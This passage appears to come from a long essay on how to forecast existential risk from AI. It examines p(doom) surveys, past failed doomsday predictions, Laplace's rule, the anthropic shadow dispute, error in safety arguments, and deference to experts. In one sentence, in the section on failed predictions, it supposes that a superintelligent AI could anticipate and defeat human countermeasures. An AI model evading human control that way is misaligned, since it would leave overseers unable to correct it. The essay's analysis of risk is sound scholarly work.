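Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academic forecasts of extinction, but they think governments should not base policy on them. They argue that a government must be able to justify a probability to the people whose freedom it restricts. A car insurer can justify its estimates with records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction caused by AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by observing thousands of small impacts and using physics to extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

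Critics say that without data or theory, the estimates are just feelings expressed as numbers. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The participants' written reasons included speculation that AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

They also list reasons the estimates may be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Stating a high "p(doom)", the informal term for the probability someone assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe, can also signal loyalty to a group. They leave out reasons the estimates may be too low, because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict AI. That is a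 reasonable political principle, but it has no bearing on whether the real risk is above or below the estimates. They also consider the superforecasters more credible than the experts, based on earlier research, but the 2025 comparison found the two groups about equally accurate.

One reader replied that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. Their claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction is itself a forecast without a proven method behind it. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader reasonably asked for policies that would also help if the risk is high.

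Ezra Karger defends the numbers for a different reason. In the interview, he says that people who debate AI policy already rely on forecasts, because they assume the risk is either large enough to matter or too small, but they rarely say how large they think it is. He admits that nobody yet knows how to reliably forecast very unlikely events, and that both groups may be wrong. Published numbers at least let people say that they are more worried than the experts, and explain what they think the experts missed.

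An example from Narayanan and Kapoor supports Karger's point. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show how differently people interpret the same number, since they would reserve the word "techno-optimist" for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. But if Khan had called herself a techno-optimist without giving a number, nobody would have discovered the disagreement.

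Sarma and colleagues, who write mainly about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, suggest using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Defence planners prepare for an attack that would do enormous damage without first agreeing on its exact probability. Sarma and colleagues also want more forecasts of what would happen if a particular decision were made. A minister who hears that a disaster has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular law would reduce that chance to 10% or make no difference.

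## What the record of failed predictions shows

With no past extinctions caused by technology to count, some people count past predictions of doom instead. They often conclude that the current warnings about AI are wrong because all the earlier warnings were. Their conclusion depends on which predictions they count and whether those predictions really failed.

### The cases side by side

| Prediction | By when | Evidence | What happened | Could prevention explain it? |
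|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller: Christ returns | 22 October 1844, after earlier dates | A verse in Daniel, reading days as years | Nothing visible | No |
| Martin: a flood devastates North America | 21 December 1954 | Messages she believed came from extraterrestrials | No flood | Only by Martin's own account |
| Bombers end civilisation | In the next war | Raids of 1917 and 1918, and faster aircraft | Ruined cities, but no collapse | Partly: radar, shelters and evacuation saved lives |
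| A nuclear bomb ignites the air | At the first test, in 1945 | An open question about nitrogen | No ignition | No |
| Nuclear winter causes mass famine | After a nuclear war | Climate models and wildfire smoke | No nuclear war | Untested |
| Ehrlich: hundreds of millions starve | The 1970s, later the 1980s too | Population growth and bad harvests in India | Fewer than 9 million deaths in great famines from 1970 to 2022 | Partly, but the new crops came before his book |
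| *The Limits to Growth*: industry and population collapse | By about 2072 | A computer model | No collapse so far | Too early to say |
| Y2K: anything from a nuisance to social breakdown | 1 January 2000 | A fault that programmers could demonstrate | Hundreds of mostly minor faults | Partly, though unprepared countries also did well |
| AI kills everyone | Often within decades; some give no date | An argument about goals, and measured progress | Still open | Too early to say |

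Five of these predictions clearly failed: Miller's, Martin's, the collapse that British politicians expected from bombing, Ehrlich's famines and the most extreme Y2K forecasts. The physicists who asked whether a bomb would ignite the air calculated that it would not. The claim about nuclear winter is untested because nobody has fought the kind of war it describes.

The evidence also varied. Miller and Martin had no testable mechanism, while the people who worried about bombers, famine and computer dates started from measured facts and mostly went wrong in estimating how society would cope. Londoners did not panic in the raids, Indian farmers planted new wheat, and engineers fixed most computer faults within days. That is a good reason to distrust any forecast that assumes people will fail to respond. It counts against some stories about AI, but the argument about superintelligence includes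 a reason the response could fail, since the system it describes could anticipate countermeasures.

Martin also said that her group had prevented its disaster, but nobody could test that claim as programmers could test the Y2K repairs.

### Possible, then imminent, then forgotten

In Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that popular predictions of technological doom follow a pattern. First, intellectuals point out that some technology would destroy civilisation if people took it to an extreme, and they are usually right. Some of them then argue that this could happen within a decade or two, which requires looser assumptions. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though usually nobody has refuted the original argument.

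One of his clearest examples is the cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread fallout that would stay lethal for years instead of days. The physicist Leo Szilard popularised the idea in 1950. Enough radioactive cobalt, spread evenly over the earth, would kill everybody outside a shelter. But weather spreads fallout very unevenly, and nobody built the bombs. The public feared worldwide irradiation for a decade or two and then gradually forgot about it.

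Ehrlich's leap from the limits of population growth to famine within ten years also fits the pattern. Nuclear winter fits less well. Landau-Taylor says public anxiety about it has mostly faded, and notes that smoke from the 2017 Canadian wildfires dissipated faster than the models predicted. Faster dissipation would make a nuclear winter shorter but would not rule one out. He attributes the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War and of the disarmament campaigns, neither of which is evidence about the climate.

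Other cases fit the pattern badly. The fear of bombers lasted about twenty years, but it ended in a war that did destroy cities, and many people felt the war had proved them right. Public alarm about Y2K lasted only a few years and ended in a single night. The idea that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere did not become a popular fear during the war, and physicists answered it with a calculation. Fear of nuclear war has lasted much longer than thirty years. Landau-Taylor can reply that it was a series of shorter fears, about blast, then fallout, then winter. But if he can divide a long fear into short ones whenever he needs to, hardly any case could count against the pattern.

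Climate change shows why the pattern isn't enough to judge whether a warning is sound. Landau-Taylor thinks the fear of an uninhabitable planet has lost momentum since about 2021, and he calls it scientifically baseless. But scientists' more limited prediction of warming has done well. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 old projections of global temperature with the observed warming, and ten matched.

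The test for AI is still to come. If popular fear began with ChatGPT in 2022, Landau-Taylor's pattern implies that it will fade between about 2042 and 2052. He complains that careful forecasters avoid being proved wrong. For example, the scenario *AI 2027* added a note explaining that 2027 was only its writers' single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032. But those medians are fairly specific, and readers will soon be able to check them. He also says that Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a point of not giving dates, although Yudkowsky's 2024 remark about five years rather than fifty came close to giving one.

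The pattern describes public attention, which is a poor measure of danger. Landau-Taylor lists several scenarios that never became widespread fears, including engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanomachines. He suggests that some did not fit the story of a civilisation destroyed by its own pride, and that the most capable activists chose other causes. Neither reason makes an engineered pandemic less likely. He usefully distinguishes evidence that a disaster is possible from evidence that it will happen soon. He accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and recommends judging each prediction on its technical merits.

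### Has every doomsday prediction failed?

The claim that every doomsday prediction has failed is true if "doomsday" means human extinction, since people are still here to make the claim. The claim is false if "doomsday" includes smaller disasters, because some warnings of mass death have come true. People often support the claim with failed predictions of smaller disasters, such as Ehrlich's, and then use it to dismiss predictions of extinction.

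Suppose a list contains only failures. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a probability from such a record alone. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, after *n* failed predictions and no successes, the chance that the next one comes true is 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). After 20 failures, that is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. After 100, it is about 1%. Even after a long record of failure, the probability would alarm most people if the prediction is extinction. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%.

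The estimated chance that a doomsday prediction will come true depends heavily on the reference class. Counting a thousand failed religious and secular prophecies gives about 0.1%. The writer Will Petillo, in a section of *Memetic Judo #1*, objects that the vast majority of doomsday claims were religious and that only a small minority had the support of many relevant experts. Among those few he lists the Malthusian crisis, which was false but hardly a prediction of doomsday, and the hole in the ozone layer, which was real until governments cooperated to stop it getting worse. If these two were the whole class and the ozone warning counted as a success, Laplace's rule would give the next expert warning a 50% chance of coming true. But the rule also gives 50% before any trials, because it starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely, and with only two cases the result mostly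 reflects that assumption.

Deciding what counts as one case is just as hard. The Millerites set several dates, but all of them came from the same calculation, so they are closer to one failure than to four or five. Laplace's rule also assumes that each trial has the same chance of success, and a prediction based on a verse in Daniel does not obviously have the same chance as one based on a computer fault.

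Counting technologies instead of predictions does not solve the problem. An EA Forum post, *a toy model for technological existential risk*, compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball stands for a technology that destroys civilisation. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far. Each safe draw should lower the estimate for the next one, so after *n* safe draws, Laplace's rule gives the chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws as

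*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

Judging only by past survival, if people have introduced 100 technologies and will introduce another 100 this century, the chance that one of the new ones ends civilisation is about 50%. If they have already introduced 10,000, it is about 1%. Nobody knows whether to count the aeroplane as one invention or each model separately. Most inventions, such as the zip fastener, could never have ended civilisation, so surviving them is little reassurance about a technology that might.

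### Why nobody remembers an extinction

Any surviving historian will find that every past prediction of human extinction failed, however large the danger was. If someone had correctly predicted extinction for 1962, nobody would be alive today to record it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because people can observe only some of the possible outcomes.

The selection effect does not excuse failed predictions of smaller disasters, because people would have survived to record them. If Ehrlich's famines had killed several hundred million people, billions of others would have remained. Most of the world would have survived Martin's flood. If bombing had destroyed British society in 1940, people elsewhere would have written about it. These disasters are missing from the record because they did not happen, and their absence counts fully against the people who predicted them.

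The Cold War is a harder case. A nuclear war might have killed hundreds of millions of people and left survivors to record it, or it might possibly have killed everyone. The selection effect applies only to the second outcome. No nuclear war of any size has happened since 1945, which is ordinary evidence about how often such wars start.

### The dispute over the anthropic shadow

Some researchers think the selection effect also makes people underestimate the risk of natural disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, imagine a supervolcano with a 50% chance of erupting in a given million years. If it erupts, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving. The probability that survivors have an eruption in their past is then

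(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

The true risk was 50%, about 5.5 times higher. Ćirković and colleagues call the part of history that survivors could not have observed the "anthropic shadow". For example, nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody to look. They conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates of events that would certainly kill everyone.

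Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic behind the anthropic shadow argument but rejects its conclusion. The calculation starts from a known risk and works out what survivors would see, whereas real survivors know what they see and have to estimate the risk. According to Thomas, survivors on a dangerous planet do tend to see unusually few eruptions, but long survival is also evidence that a planet is not dangerous. The two effects cancel, so the observed frequency of eruptions is a reliable guide to the risk.

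In a hypothetical example, 100,000 dangerous planets each have a supervolcano that erupts in half of all periods. Another 100,000 planets each have one that erupts in one period out of eleven. Each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone on its planet.

| After eleven periods | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that still have inhabitants | About 140 | About 39,000 |
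| Of these, planets with exactly one past eruption | About 54 | About 3,900 |

The survivors on dangerous planets have had one eruption on average, when the true rate implies five or six. They would badly underestimate their danger if they trusted that record. But someone who finds one eruption in her planet's past, and doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on, should put the odds at about 72 to 1 that it is a safer one.

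Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who studies the earth's history and would exist whatever happened on earth. She finds that humans are still alive, but she could have found that an eruption had wiped them out. Nobody would tell her to correct for a shadow. A person on earth has the same evidence about eruptions as she does, so he should reach the same estimate. Thomas admits that this step depends on a disputed principle about when people should match their credences to known chances.

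Toby Crisford had already argued something similar in an EA Forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He concluded that the effect holds only if people make a peculiar choice about which observers to count. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow and estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves at least millions of years. He also infers that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so a surprisingly small human action could trigger one. If Thomas is right, this inference is unsupported, because a long history without such a catastrophe is evidence that the planet is stable.

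Thomas has the better argument, but the practical difference can be small. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) estimates how often a cosmic event destroys planets, partly because some people feared that a particle accelerator could cause one. To avoid the selection effect, the paper uses the earth's formation date. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. The paper concludes that the typical time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years. The simpler method that Thomas defends gives at least 4.5 billion.

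The dispute matters even less for new technologies because their record is short. Suppose an observer in 1945 thought the yearly risk of extinction was equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. After eighty years of survival, Thomas's reasoning should lower her confidence in the higher figure from 50% to about 31%. A believer in the anthropic shadow might leave it at 50%. Both would still have to take the higher figure seriously. Our species' 200,000 years of survival are much stronger evidence, but they show that natural dangers such as asteroids rarely cause extinction, and are almost no guide to the risk from weapons that have existed for only a lifetime.

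### Warnings that people ignored

People have also ignored warnings that proved right. The European Environment Agency collected examples in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001). In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos in common use until 1999.

*Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, describes sudden disasters that experts had warned about. The hurricane researcher Ivor van Heerden warned for years that a storm could flood New Orleans, and in 2005 Hurricane Katrina did so, killing more than a thousand people. In 2009 the earthquake researcher Yukinobu Okamura told officials reviewing the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant that an enormous tsunami had struck that part of Japan in 869. The plant still lacked adequate defences when another struck in 2011.

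These examples show that experts who predict disaster are sometimes right, but not how often. Clarke and Eddy looked for people whose warnings had come true, so their book leaves out equally confident experts who were mistaken. A list of failed prophecies has the opposite bias. A fair count would have to start with every serious warning from a given period, before anyone knew the results.

In the agency's second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had acted on a false alarm, and concluded that only four were false alarms. They did not count an alarm as false if scientists still disagreed about the risk, so a critic who counted those cases would probably find more than four. The cases also involved dangers such as chemicals and disease, not the end of civilisation. They therefore give little reason to trust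 a prediction of extinction, even if they are a reason to trust regulators' warnings about a food additive.

### How much a religious resemblance should count

A warning's resemblance to a religious apocalypse can be evidence against it if false warnings are more likely than true ones to have that form. The size of the effect depends on how much more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a listener gives a warning a 2% chance of being true, and that 80% of false warnings and 60% of true ones take an apocalyptic form. After noticing the resemblance, she should give the warning a probability of

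(0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.8) ≈ 1.5%

Her estimate hardly changes. If only 10% of true warnings looked apocalyptic, it would fall eightfold, to about 0.25%. Critics who treat the resemblance as decisive therefore need to show that true warnings of global disaster seldom look apocalyptic. It seems unlikely that they seldom do, because any warning of a real disaster has to describe a crisis and urge people to act. A more specific resemblance, such as the one between Roko's vengeful machine and hell, should count for more.

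If an apocalyptic form makes a warning less credible, its absence must make a warning more credible. On the first set of figures, the probability that a warning is correct should rise from 2% to about 4% if it lacks that form. Critics rarely make this adjustment for technical, undramatic warnings. They may also count the same evidence twice, by basing the 2% on how often apocalyptic predictions come true and then lowering it because the warning sounds apocalyptic.

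## The case for calibrated humility, and its limits

A warning's resemblance to a religious apocalypse is only weak evidence against it, so a listener mostly has to judge the argument behind it. That argument may contain a mistake, and so may an argument that there is nothing to fear. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how much the possibility of a mistaken argument should change an estimate. Its main example is a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the earth.

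### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Suppose a scientific report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Scientists can allow for particular errors they suspect, but no calculation can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either with the argument sound or with the argument flawed. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

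P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a minister thinks the report has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Her estimate should be

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far likelier explanation than a billion-to-one accident.

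One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting it right. Physicists may well be more careful than either group, but probably not thousands of times more.

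Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation, model and theory. Rechecking the arithmetic can catch only the first kind. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood the physics but left a reaction out of their model. Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundred times too young, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

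### The collider that might have destroyed the earth

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at almost the speed of light. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Some had also feared that an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

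Physicists replied that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the moon and stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying them. One team used this argument to calculate that RHIC's risk of producing dangerous strange matter was below two in a billion per year.

Their calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the argument was in fact flawed, because it left out the selection effect in the earth's survival. The conclusion still held when the two corrected for this, and they found an even lower limit on the risk, less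 than one in a trillion per year.

For the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used three arguments, each of which would still apply if the previous one failed:

- Several theories predict that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once.
- If black holes did not evaporate, they should also keep their electric charge. The earth would then have trapped the ones that cosmic rays produce, and it has survived.
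- If black holes were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If two arguments are independent and each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's arguments share some physics, so they are not fully independent, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

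According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Replacing a number that small with 10⁻¹⁵ would hardly change the overall risk estimate, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the arguments are wrong.

Ord and colleagues thought the LHC's safety report should not settle whether the experiment was safe. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

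This last figure is the weakest part of their case. The RHIC example suggests that most flaws in a safety argument do not mean disaster, and a physicist could reasonably choose a number far below 0.15%. But she would have to defend that number, which is what they were asking for. The LHC's safe operation since then is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because someone who put it at one in a million would also have expected safe operation.

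### Why extreme estimates change most

The same formula applies to confident predictions of doom. These examples use invented figures, and in each the estimate falls back to 2% if the argument fails.

| Conclusion of the argument | Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly kill everyone | 95% | 50% | About 49% |
| AI might kill everyone | 10% | 90% | About 9% |
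| AI will almost certainly not kill everyone | 0.01% | 90% | About 0.2% |

Doubt about the argument nearly halves the risk estimate in the confident prediction of doom, raises the one in the confident prediction of safety about twentyfold, and hardly changes the moderate one. Ord and colleagues agree that extra uncertainty can, in general, lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it, but if an estimate is already one in a billion, almost any other figure would be higher.

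A person who doubts an argument moves towards what she would believe without it. If her fallback estimate of the risk from AI were 20% instead of 2%, the estimate in the first row would be about 58%. Much of the disagreement about AI is about this fallback estimate, which depends on base rates and on which other arguments she accepts.

### Long chains of argument

Many arguments about catastrophe have several steps. If six things must all happen for AI to kill everyone, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is

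0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%

A long, detailed story about the future can be unlikely even when each step is likely, because all the steps have to happen for the story to come true. This is a good reason to distrust such stories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that people can make almost anything look unlikely by multiplying probabilities this way, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives less than 2% overall, but Trump won. One surprising result cannot prove the estimate wrong, but Yudkowsky objects to the method because a candidate who survives five stages has shown that he is strong and should have a better than even chance at the sixth.

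Someone who ignores this gets the conditional probabilities wrong. Suppose that 80% of the students on a course are good enough to pass all six exams, and the other 20% fail all six. Each exam then has a pass rate of 80%. Multiplying the six pass rates gives 26% as the share of students who pass everything, but the true share is 80%.

The other common mistake is leaving out other routes to the same result. If AI could also cause extinction in a second, independent way with a 20% chance, the total would rise from 26% to about 41%. The multiplication rule is correct, so neither mistake is a reason to stop multiplying. People who list many routes to disaster can also overestimate the total by treating overlapping routes as independent. Ten routes with a 5% chance each give a total of about 40% if they are independent, but much less if most of them are versions of the same scenario.

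It also matters which outcome the forecaster divides into steps. If humanity survives superintelligence only when six things go right, each with an 80% chance, its chance of surviving is 26%. A forecaster can check her estimate by breaking down survival and catastrophe separately. If the two probabilities do not add up to 100%, at least one breakdown is wrong.

### Does uncertainty mean safety?

The economist Tyler Cowen proposed a more sweeping kind of humility in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to. He wrote that "radical agnosticism is the correct response" because every specific scenario is unlikely. He also warned that destruction is easier to describe than creation, so people who keep imagining the future will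 talk themselves into pessimism. Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, read the post as a call for epistemic humility.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which criticizes the argument that since we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what the aliens would do, but that would not be a reason to relax. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is to kill everyone, would not show that the danger is only 1%, because those possibilities are not equally likely.

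Besides arguing that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, Cowen gave reasons to go ahead with it. He thought that the long period of stability most living Americans had known was ending anyway, that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and that the United States should stay ahead of China. He concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he also supported research on alignment and had funded some of it. But these reasons are forecasts too. If nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, nobody can know whether Cowen was right to expect the benefits to outweigh the harm. He is right that people can imagine destruction too easily, and a forecaster should correct for that by an amount she can defend.

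Alexander, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33%, goes too far in the other direction when he writes that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50%. Ignorance alone does not determine a probability. "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI turns out to matter little" cannot each have a 50% chance, because no two of them can happen together and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.

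A person who does not know which method to trust can instead divide her confidence among several. Suppose she gives 60% to a historical record that suggests a risk of 0.01%, 30% to a survey that suggests 3%, and 10% to a comparison with earlier human species that suggests 20%. Her overall estimate is about 2.9%, high enough to justify a good deal of research. But more than two-thirds of that estimate comes from the method she trusts least. Adding another frightening comparison would raise it again, so she needs a reason for including each method and for the weight she gives it.

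Alexander had earlier written parables about rules of thumb that are nearly always right. In one, a security guard decides that every noise is the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, and Alexander says a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it could replace him. In *Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends the rule. A guard who knows that noises are almost always the wind is better informed than one who expects a robbery half the time, as long as he gets up when he hears glass breaking. False alarms also do harm. Alexander's second character, a doctor who tells everybody to take two aspirin, might see 160,000 patients in her career and miss three cancers, while sparing many others needless tests and treatment.

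Mowshowitz also argues that a futurist who says that nothing will ever change would get a terrible score the first time he was wrong. That would not happen under the Brier score, which gives forecasts of 0% and 0.1% nearly the same score even when the event happens.

### Giving priority to the bad prognosis

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when experts disagree about a powerful technology and humanity's existence may be at stake, people should give more weight to the bad prognosis than to the good one, even if the good one is more likely. He thought people may gamble with their own money but not with the existence of future people to make life better than it is, because humanity doesn't need perfection and couldn't recover from extinction. He also thought it unfair to mock people for raising an alarm that helped prevent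 a disaster.

Jonas's rule is about what to do, so a person can accept it while believing that the bad prognosis is probably false. It works well when waiting does little harm, as would have been the case if a collider had been delayed for another safety review. It helps much less when both choices have a bad prognosis. Stopping AI might leave people defenceless against a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop, so both supporters and opponents of stopping it could appeal to Jonas.

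His rule also has no numerical threshold, which exposes it to an objection known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands ten dollars from a woman and says that otherwise he will use magic to kill a trillion people. If she gives this a one in a billion chance of being true, the expected number of deaths is 1,000, and paying him seems worthwhile. If she lowers the probability, he can threaten to kill more people.

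*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that the greater the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before people take it seriously. It compares warnings about AI with those of Roger Boisjoly and his fellow engineers, who also had no large statistical trials to support them when they tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. It replies to the mugging objection that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". That is true of the published estimates, but the mugger could also claim a high probability. The difference must be that people who warn about AI can describe how the disaster would happen and cite evidence for parts of the argument.

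Ord and colleagues faced a similar objection, that on their reasoning nobody could safely drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They answered that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils and probably for muggers, but it does not settle what to do about a danger with a plausible mechanism and a minute probability. Philosophers have not agreed on how improbable such a danger must be before people may ignore it. A partial solution is to require less evidence for funding research than for banning something, because a mistaken study does far less harm than a mistaken ban.

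### Whether to defer to experts

Someone who doubts her own judgement might adopt other people's. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that people should usually put expert consensus above their own convictions. Yudkowsky argues the opposite in *Inadequate Equilibria*, also published in 2017, because he thinks institutions often have incentives that lead them away from the truth, and a careful outsider can sometimes tell when this has happened. He answers the worry that cranks think the same about themselves by arguing that a dreamer may wrongly believe she is awake, but this does not oblige people who are awake to doubt that they are.

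In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis says the dispute comes down to whether experts are wrong fairly often in ways outsiders could avoid, and whether outsiders can reliably identify those cases. Yudkowsky needs both claims to be true, and the second is much harder to support. Lewis credits Yudkowsky's circle with one big success, its early attention to AI, and very little else. Another commenter thinks its record is very strong. Neither gives a full list of the group's predictions, so the record can't yet support either side.

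Deference can also make a group less accurate. Suppose Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely and Beatrice thinks it is 40% likely. Beatrice moves toward his view and announces 60%. Charlie, whose own view is also 40%, averages it with the other two figures and gets 60%. The average of their three original views is 53%, but Charlie has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis proposes that people report their own view separately from what they believe after taking account of everyone else's.

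The benefit of a group depends on its members judging independently. If eleven jurors each have a 60% chance of being right and decide independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that people who cooperate in groups like juries may be modest about their own standards, even though many philosophers think this is incoherent. A juror can doubt that she is the best judge in the room and still help the group by voting according to her own judgment.

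There is no consensus on AI to defer to, because the AI experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave very different estimates. Experts who have read the same surveys and essays also provide less independent evidence than the same number of experts who formed their views separately.

### Habits that make a forecast more useful

A forecast should specify the event and the date. Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that famine would strike in the 1970s, but he deserves some credit for making a forecast that readers could check.

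Forecasters who give a range as well as a single number show how firmly they hold that number. Two people may both say 5% when one considers anything from 4% to 6% reasonable and the other anything from 0.1% to 20%. They might make the same bet today, but a good new study should usually change the second person's estimate much more.

Forecasters should also say in advance what would change their minds, which makes it harder to explain away a failed prediction as Hiram Edson did in 1844. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% and says that a certain test result, which she thinks has a 10% chance, would raise it to 20%. If the test comes out the other way, she has to lower her estimate to about 3.3%, because her possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to her current 5%. If neither result would change her estimate, the test is irrelevant to her view and she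 should stop citing it.

Before publishing a very low or very high estimate, a forecaster can ask other people to repeat the calculation independently. Ord and colleagues also recommend setting up a blue team that tries to assess the risk objectively and a red team that tries to show that the danger is real. The teams criticise each other's work over several rounds, which makes it harder for everyone to drift towards the answer they want.

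Finally, forecasters should keep the probability of a catastrophe separate from the decision about what to do. People confused the two when they treated the British air-raid figures, a worst case meant for planning, as the expected outcome. A forecaster who doubles her estimate to make governments act, or halves it to avoid panic, causes the same confusion. If she reports 5% and then argues separately that 5% is too high a risk to accept, a reader who disagrees can tell whether he is disputing her evidence or her view of which risks are worth taking.
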